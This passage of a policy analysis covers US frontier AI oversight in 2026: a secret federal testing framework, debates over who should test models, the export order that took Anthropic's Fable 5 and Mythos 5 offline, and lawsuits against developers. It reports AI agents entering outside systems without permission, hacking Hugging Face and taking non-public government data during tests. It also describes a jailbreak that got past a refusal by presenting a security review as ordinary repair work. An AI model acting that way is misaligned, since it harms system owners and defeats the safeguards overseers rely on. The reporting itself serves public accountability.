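The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Under the order's wording, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also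 provided no new money.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on August 4 but didn't plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

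The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train their models to look safe on tests they had seen. That reason doesn't apply to rules about confidentiality, deadlines or who qualifies as a trusted partner. Companies that weren't invited to the meeting didn't know what the framework contained, and it was unclear whether allied governments could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

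Nolan reported that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but that a person familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. Officials reportedly want to review a version as close to the finished product as possible. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review in high-security facilities, and access for employees would be limited. If those employees include the developer's own staff, the review would also restrict internal use, which most disclosure laws do not cover.

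Open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework. This may help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they have one less requirement to meet. But some developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Smaller companies also worry that a few large rivals are shaping the rules in private. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most on security grounds. CAISI can download and test those models without anyone's permission, and it has assessed GLM-5.2, but only after its release, when nobody can recall the weights.

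Critics who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have attacked the secrecy. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That overstates the order's legal effect, but a company that had just seen the government take a competitor's models offline might not feel free to refuse. If companies take part mainly because they fear the same treatment, they have the burden of a licensing system but no published criteria or clear way to appeal.

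### Who should do the testing?

Proposals for a permanent system differ most over who should examine the models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Congress should seriously consider a government tester. There are only about five frontier developers, so for now an agency could handle the work without the private assessors that governments often use when officials have too much to do. An agency would also have access to classified knowledge about weapons and wouldn't depend on the developers for money.

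A government tester can come under political pressure, though. Collin Burns, who became CAISI's director in April 2026, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic. Former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think the closer link could bring the center more money and influence. An agency under White House control would also be testing the models of Anthropic, which is fighting the administration in court.

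The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess whether developers control catastrophic risk adequately. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors in the House, wants a civilian agency in charge rather than the security services. Several IVOs could develop different methods and pay salaries that a government agency can't match. But if developers could choose among them, an IVO might attract clients by being lenient. The system would then depend on whether officials checked the IVOs' work and withdrew licences from careless ones. Khan also points out that hardly any organisations are qualified to do this work today.

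The remaining option is for the developer to choose and pay its evaluator, as Illinois's audit rule allows. This arrangement is quick to set up, and a willing company can give an evaluator deep access, as Anthropic did for METR's November review. But the company can also narrow the questions or stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that frontier companies now largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Licensing evaluators would reduce only part of that control. A law could go further by setting the minimum scope and access for evaluations and requiring that a regulator receive the unredacted findings.

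The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to test models. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. They would also check the NSA's work, because under the order the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal looks like a practical way to test for weapons-related skills, but the centres would need developers' cooperation, or a new law, to examine how companies use models internally.

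### A compulsory test with a deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

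Khan concludes that this would be more "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" than a gate. (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) Publicity and the threat of lawsuits might make a company fix many faults, but they offer less protection against a catastrophe, because damages awarded afterwards can't undo the harm. The deadline is also a weakness. If several companies finished models in the same month, CAISI would be less likely to complete its tests in time, and the models could be released anyway.

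More money would help CAISI. Khan estimates that a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, implies about $100 million a year for the center, ten times its current budget. The main costs would be experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, and secure computing facilities. But there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and money can't quickly produce them. CAISI would develop those methods with the companies it tests, so the companies would help decide what counts as dangerous.

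Without a deadline, though, an understaffed or hostile agency could keep a model off the market by never finishing its work. A short, fixed delay also fits better with the Supreme Court's limits on licensing speech, if courts decide that releasing a model is speech. As a compromise, Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

Anthropic published a rival proposal eight days after OpenAI's. It would create a testing system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This would give bad results consequences, but it would also make testing errors more harmful. An official who relied on a flawed test could keep a useful and safe model from the public, while under OpenAI's plan the developer could publish its objections and release the model.

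## What happened when Washington forced two released models offline?

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 made federal review of frontier models voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis by a law professor who used to advise the Justice Department on national security.

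### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They shared one underlying model but had different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, which used it to find and fix security holes. US and British government testers had helped probe Fable's safeguards before the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the release several times and nobody had objected.

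On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the government then called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

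Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access to both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

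Lutnick apparently intended the worldwide shutdown. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that the order meant the company couldn't keep the model available, Lutnick reportedly replied, "That's the point." *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report of the exchange.

Anthropic and the government then negotiated daily. On June 26 Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original order until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. It restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations,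 and said it was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners. Officials therefore still had some influence over who got Mythos 5 after the legal requirement ended.

### How serious was the flaw?

The government published no technical evidence. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, made its fullest public case in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). CyberScoop reported that officials reasoned that if American researchers could do this within days of the launch, foreign adversaries could too. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have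 avoided the order by pausing access.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

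Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report while the order was in force. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used public code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argued that defenders do this work every day and that blocking it would make the model worse at defence. Her account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her to read the report, though she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

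These accounts are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have produced on harder targets. The best argument for the government's alarm is that a safeguard that fails on a harmless example can later fail on a dangerous one. thezvi proposed testing this directly by taking real software in which Mythos had found a vulnerability that weaker models missed, and seeing whether the technique got Fable to find it. Anthropic's published comparisons used only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, though Anthropic did conclude that the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

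Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding requests, as Moussouris had predicted any fix would. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described their view accurately, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

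Officials may also have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to the model, and later that the concern involved a partner company, reportedly a South Korean telecoms provider. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. The government hasn't confirmed the suspicion, but it would help explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos as well, when the dispute was about Fable's safeguards.

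### How a letter became a licence requirement

Lutnick acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Ordinarily BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and companies check whether they need a licence to send an item to a particular country.

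BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has often sent such letters to American companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

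Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

- 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

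Both provisions fit this order awkwardly. The rule on military intelligence applies to listed countries, so it doesn't obviously justify stopping a hospital in Canada from using the models. Mayer Brown accepted that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing diversion to foreign spies, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. On the emerging-technology provision, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on June 18 whether the department had first gone through the interagency and public-notice process in the next paragraph of the statute. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the order.

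The "deemed export" rule let Lutnick restrict foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's country of most recent citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. The table applies the rule to Larch, the invented developer from earlier sections, and assumes that a model's weights count as controlled technology.

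| What Larch does | Is it an export? |
| --- | --- |
| Sends the weights to an office in Lyon | Yes |
| Gives the weights to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who has a temporary visa | Yes, a deemed export to Canada |
| Gives the weights to a Canadian engineer who is a US permanent resident | No |
| Lets a customer in Lyon send questions to the model | Disputed |
| Lets the engineer with the temporary visa send questions to the model | Disputed |

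The deemed export rule can be very disruptive for companies that hire internationally. The Biden administration exempted most of its emerging technology controls from the rule for that reason, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology policy.

### Does using a hosted model export anything?

Fable's users sent text to Anthropic's servers and got text back, without ever receiving the model's weights. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat this kind of remote software use as an export, and Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

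Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* took this argument further. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone isn't enough. The government could answer that a foreign laboratory might copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the essay noted that the treatment of ordinary software weighs against this answer. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code, which programmers write, from object code, which computers run, yet the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export.

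Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, because export law might apply to several things. Weights were the easiest case, but a rule about them would affect only foreign employees who handle them, not ordinary users. The law might also cover dangerous answers, since the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. General remote use of the model was the hardest case, and Rozenshtein doubted that it counted as an export. To justify a complete ban, officials would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block dangerous answers.

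Rozenshtein published this on June 15, a day before Bloomberg printed the letter. In it, Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or identifying any controlled item that those answers would help someone build. The order therefore omitted the theory that best supported a ban, so the Harvard essay's doubts seem stronger than Rozenshtein's case for plausibility. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, presented the government's side, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That may well be a good reason to control Fable's weights, but it doesn't explain how a user who never receives the weights has received an export.

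The Harvard essay also suggested that Anthropic might use an exemption for widely distributed software. A developer would struggle to combine that defence with the argument that its users never receive the software.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic obeyed the letter and didn't challenge it in court. thezvi thought the company would probably have won on the legal merits, but that suing would have ruined its chance of a settlement. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its litigation software around Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing that Anthropic had promised it access by contract, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) and The Next Web (2026).

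In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, Legion argued that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" (quoted in Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). It also relied on the rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* that agencies need clear permission from Congress for major decisions. Legion told the court that losing Fable was threatening its survival.

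Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), which its law firm posted on July 31. No judge decided whether Commerce had the authority it claimed. The next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty, and perhaps the same choice between a slow lawsuit and a quick deal.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified about the order to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said that it had gone through no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler wouldn't confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but said the order was based on the government's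 own assessment of the danger and not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI. His testimony didn't establish whether anyone at CAISI had assessed the jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter.

### Would another federal power have worked better?

Emergency economic powers avoid part of the problem with the word "export". Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. A president might therefore cut off named foreign users more easily under this law than under export rules.

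The Act would still be a poor tool for stopping a model altogether. Congress barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable's answers fell within that exemption. The Harvard essay considered whether officials could rely on an existing emergency over foreign threats to American communications technology, but the order declaring that emergency was designed to control imports from adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The courts have become less willing to read the Act broadly, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under it.

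The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company supply something than to making it stop. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other orders, allocate materials, services and facilities, and gather information about industry. Biden's reporting rule and the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic both drew on these powers. A president might try to stretch the allocation power by reserving a developer's computers for defence work, which would leave fewer for the public. But the Act allows control over general distribution in the civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to national defence. Officials wanted Fable offline because they thought it was dangerous, not because it was scarce.

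Export rules are stricter for weapons than for dual-use technology, but R Street, a free-market think tank, argued that a general-purpose chatbot is neither a weapon nor the technical data for one. Export control was probably the quickest of these tools because BIS could impose it on one company with a single letter, but it wasn't necessarily the best legal fit.

### Hours to stop, weeks to restart

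The models went offline roughly a day after Amazon's call and less than five hours after the letter. Officials could act this fast because Anthropic hosted the models and nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve the order. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that could find the same vulnerabilities, stayed available because an American export order couldn't shut it down.

Restoring the models took far longer because nobody had set out what Anthropic had to do. Sacks wrote on June 13 that the government wanted to lift the order once the company had patched the jailbreak, but that was an adviser's post, and Lutnick's letter specified only how to apply for a licence. On June 26 Lutnick cited "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the restrictions and the list of approved users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).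 Axios added that it wasn't clear exactly how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

The final terms covered much more than the flaw in Fable. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, assign staff to help them with testing, and set aside computing power for government research. The company described several of these commitments as extensions of existing work, and they may improve oversight. But it negotiated them while its best products were off the market, so they were not entirely voluntary.

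Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to act, and Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum with no details. Both accounts of the warning can be true, since officials could have asked for a withdrawal all morning without providing evidence that Anthropic could check. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence from the government when it announced the shutdown. Only two days earlier, Amodei had called for a federal power to block dangerous models. The company objected to the process and the standard of evidence, and warned that no developer could release anything if officials withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks.

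### Users and allies

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them probably had to switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's. Businesses that had built products on Fable had less choice. Organisations using Mythos to protect their systems lost it in the middle of that work. Moussouris and other security specialists signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. The public accounts don't identify any cyberattack that the order prevented, or any that succeeded because defenders had lost the models.

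Foreign governments learned that an American official could cut off their access overnight. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and the administration refused, according to press reports quoted by thezvi. An official called exempting any one country "completely illogical". Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable before its release. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. According to the same article, a presidential memorandum issued a week before the order had told US security agencies to make sure that no supplier could cut off their access in this way.

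CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, and R Street both argued that the episode would push allies towards Chinese models or models of their own. The prediction is reasonable, and the security executive Alex Stamos told The Verge that companies were already signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers. But neither institute gave figures for how many customers had left, and backup contracts are cheap and companies may never use them.

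### Retaliation, or a licensing system?

Some commentators thought the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation in court, but the public evidence is inconclusive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this view by celebrating the export controls and writing that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Other companies' models could do what Amazon had shown Fable doing, yet BIS is not known to have sent a letter about them. However, Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. The government also lifted the order within three weeks, which would be surprising if it mainly wanted to hurt the company.

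There's better evidence that Washington had begun to license frontier models in practice. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". When a member of Congress asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary framework, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

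Developers could reasonably take that as a threat, but no published rule required OpenAI to wait. The company released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9.

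## How are developers held to account after release?

The United States ordinarily holds developers to account through lawsuits and fines, which work far more slowly than the export order that took Anthropic's models offline within hours. Some lawsuits and fines can change a model or how a company builds it, while others only cost the company money. On July 21, 2026, 12 days after releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. By mid-November, ten states were suing the company over either its testing or ChatGPT's effect on users.

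| Route | What it can change | What it can cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty under a frontier safety law | Nothing directly | In California, up to $1 million per violation |
| State suit under consumer-protection or nuisance law | The product, its marketing, or how the company tests it | Civil penalties, refunds, surrendered profits |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case | Business practices; in some cases the FTC can make a company delete a model | Usually nothing for a first breach, then a penalty for each breach of an order |
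| Private damages claim | Sometimes the product, if the judge adds an injunction | Compensation, and sometimes punitive damages |
| Suit to halt development | Whether the company may build the next model | Lost time and sales |

### The first complaint under S.B. 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating S.B. 53 by breaching its own safety framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the framework. At that level, the framework requires extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

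OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in its tests. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI also conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy measures.

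The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, the office had announced no penalty case under S.B. 53, so nobody knows how a court would apply the law. The state would probably find this case against OpenAI hard to win, because the company wrote the standard, interpreted it, and designed the tests that decided whether it applied. Even a win wouldn't take the model off the market, because the penalty clause, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, provides only for a fine based on the violation's severity.

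The attorney general might avoid that limit by using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge order a business to stop a practice that another statute forbids.

### State suits under consumer law

Every state bans deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general can enforce the ban without waiting for an injured customer to sue. In late 2025, 42 attorneys general sent AI companies a letter demanding better safeguards and more testing of chatbots, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The letter referred to at least six deaths.

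On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reported that the states allege the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be so agreeable that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages self-harm. Nebraska also relies on a law about designing online services for children, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. The states want civil penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, and court orders changing how ChatGPT behaves. Some also want OpenAI to delete personal data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors.

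Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that OpenAI answered that no system is perfect, that it had added protections for young users, and that it would work with states on realistic policies for the whole industry. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and the new officeholders could continue, narrow or drop their states' suits before any trial. Attorneys general from both parties joined the October filings, so a change of party would not necessarily end the suits.

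Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's suit against OpenAI on November 16, over testing rather than chatbots. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Under public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community, the state argues that the danger to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The state says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, and that in June its models took non-public data from Australian government websites.

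Neither claim depends on a model's release, so California can use them to challenge conduct that frontier safety laws mostly address through disclosure requirements. Bonta is asking for penalties, the company's gains, and an order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

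In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has found. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

Pusateri has a point about the remedy, though not about whether OpenAI's tests were safe. In August, OpenAI had asked California to amend S.B. 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Bonta is now seeking much the same requirement for OpenAI alone. A court order against OpenAI wouldn't bind Anthropic, whose models also entered outside systems during tests, but a statute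 would bind both. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a general rule could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology.

The nuisance claim may be the harder of the two to win. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court made former lead-paint manufacturers help pay to remove old paint from homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of a lawful product. California can answer that it is challenging OpenAI's own testing, not what customers did with a product.

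### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2025 it demanded information from large technology companies about how they protect children who use chatbot companions, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). A newer inquiry, begun in the summer of 2026, deals directly with frontier safety. The commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

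Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The FTC has limited power to make companies pay. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that it can't use one of its main powers to go straight to court to recover consumers' losses. It can, however, obtain an order requiring the company to make specific changes, and each later breach of that order can cost the company more than $50,000.

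In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, the developer of a photo-storage app, delete facial-recognition models that it had trained on users' photos. The same remedy could remove a frontier model altogether. But Everalbum had misled users about what it did with their photos, so the order took away something the company had gained by deception. Ordering a developer to delete a lawfully trained model because it was good at hacking would be a bigger step.

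### Private damages claims

OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental health crises and acts of violence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco, makes the typical claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. Lines brings the first two claims partly under strict product liability, which requires a plaintiff to prove that a defective product caused the harm but not that the company was careless.

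It is debatable whether a chatbot counts as a "product" under product liability law, which developed around physical goods. A Senate bill would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products, and would let injured people, states and the US attorney general sue under federal law, according to Faegre Drinker.

Most of these plaintiffs want compensation, but some also want to change the product. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman suing as Doe. She alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions, and that OpenAI called her report of the abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but then did nothing about the account. She wants punitive damages and an injunction changing how ChatGPT behaves.

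Causation is the main obstacle to holding a developer accountable when a person made the final decision to do harm. After Florida opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was a general-purpose tool and was "not responsible for this terrible crime", as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. OpenAI would find it much harder to make that argument about the attack on Hugging Face. It has acknowledged that its own agents carried out the attack, and no outsider told them to.

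### Suits to halt development

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, and on September 28 Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and third-party approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). No US statute lets an official order such a restriction. Uthmeier cited Altman's statements that AI was advancing so fast that countries needed to work together on safety, and argued that OpenAI had asked the government "to tie them to the mast".

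OpenAI pointed out that three days earlier it had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still lists the motion as under deliberation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

If the court granted the motion, one company would face an approval requirement that its rivals did not. The judge, in a rural Florida county, would also have to decide who counts as independent, which tests a model must pass, and whether a Florida court can control research in San Francisco. The October suits raise a similar difficulty because they ask courts to stop OpenAI from building models that can improve themselves unless it shows that the models are aligned with human values. No accepted test can show that, so the order, read literally,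 would amount to a ban.

On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits went further and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Like Bonta, they rely on California's unfair-competition rules. They also cite company leaders' warnings, as Uthmeier did, here that the technology could threaten humanity.

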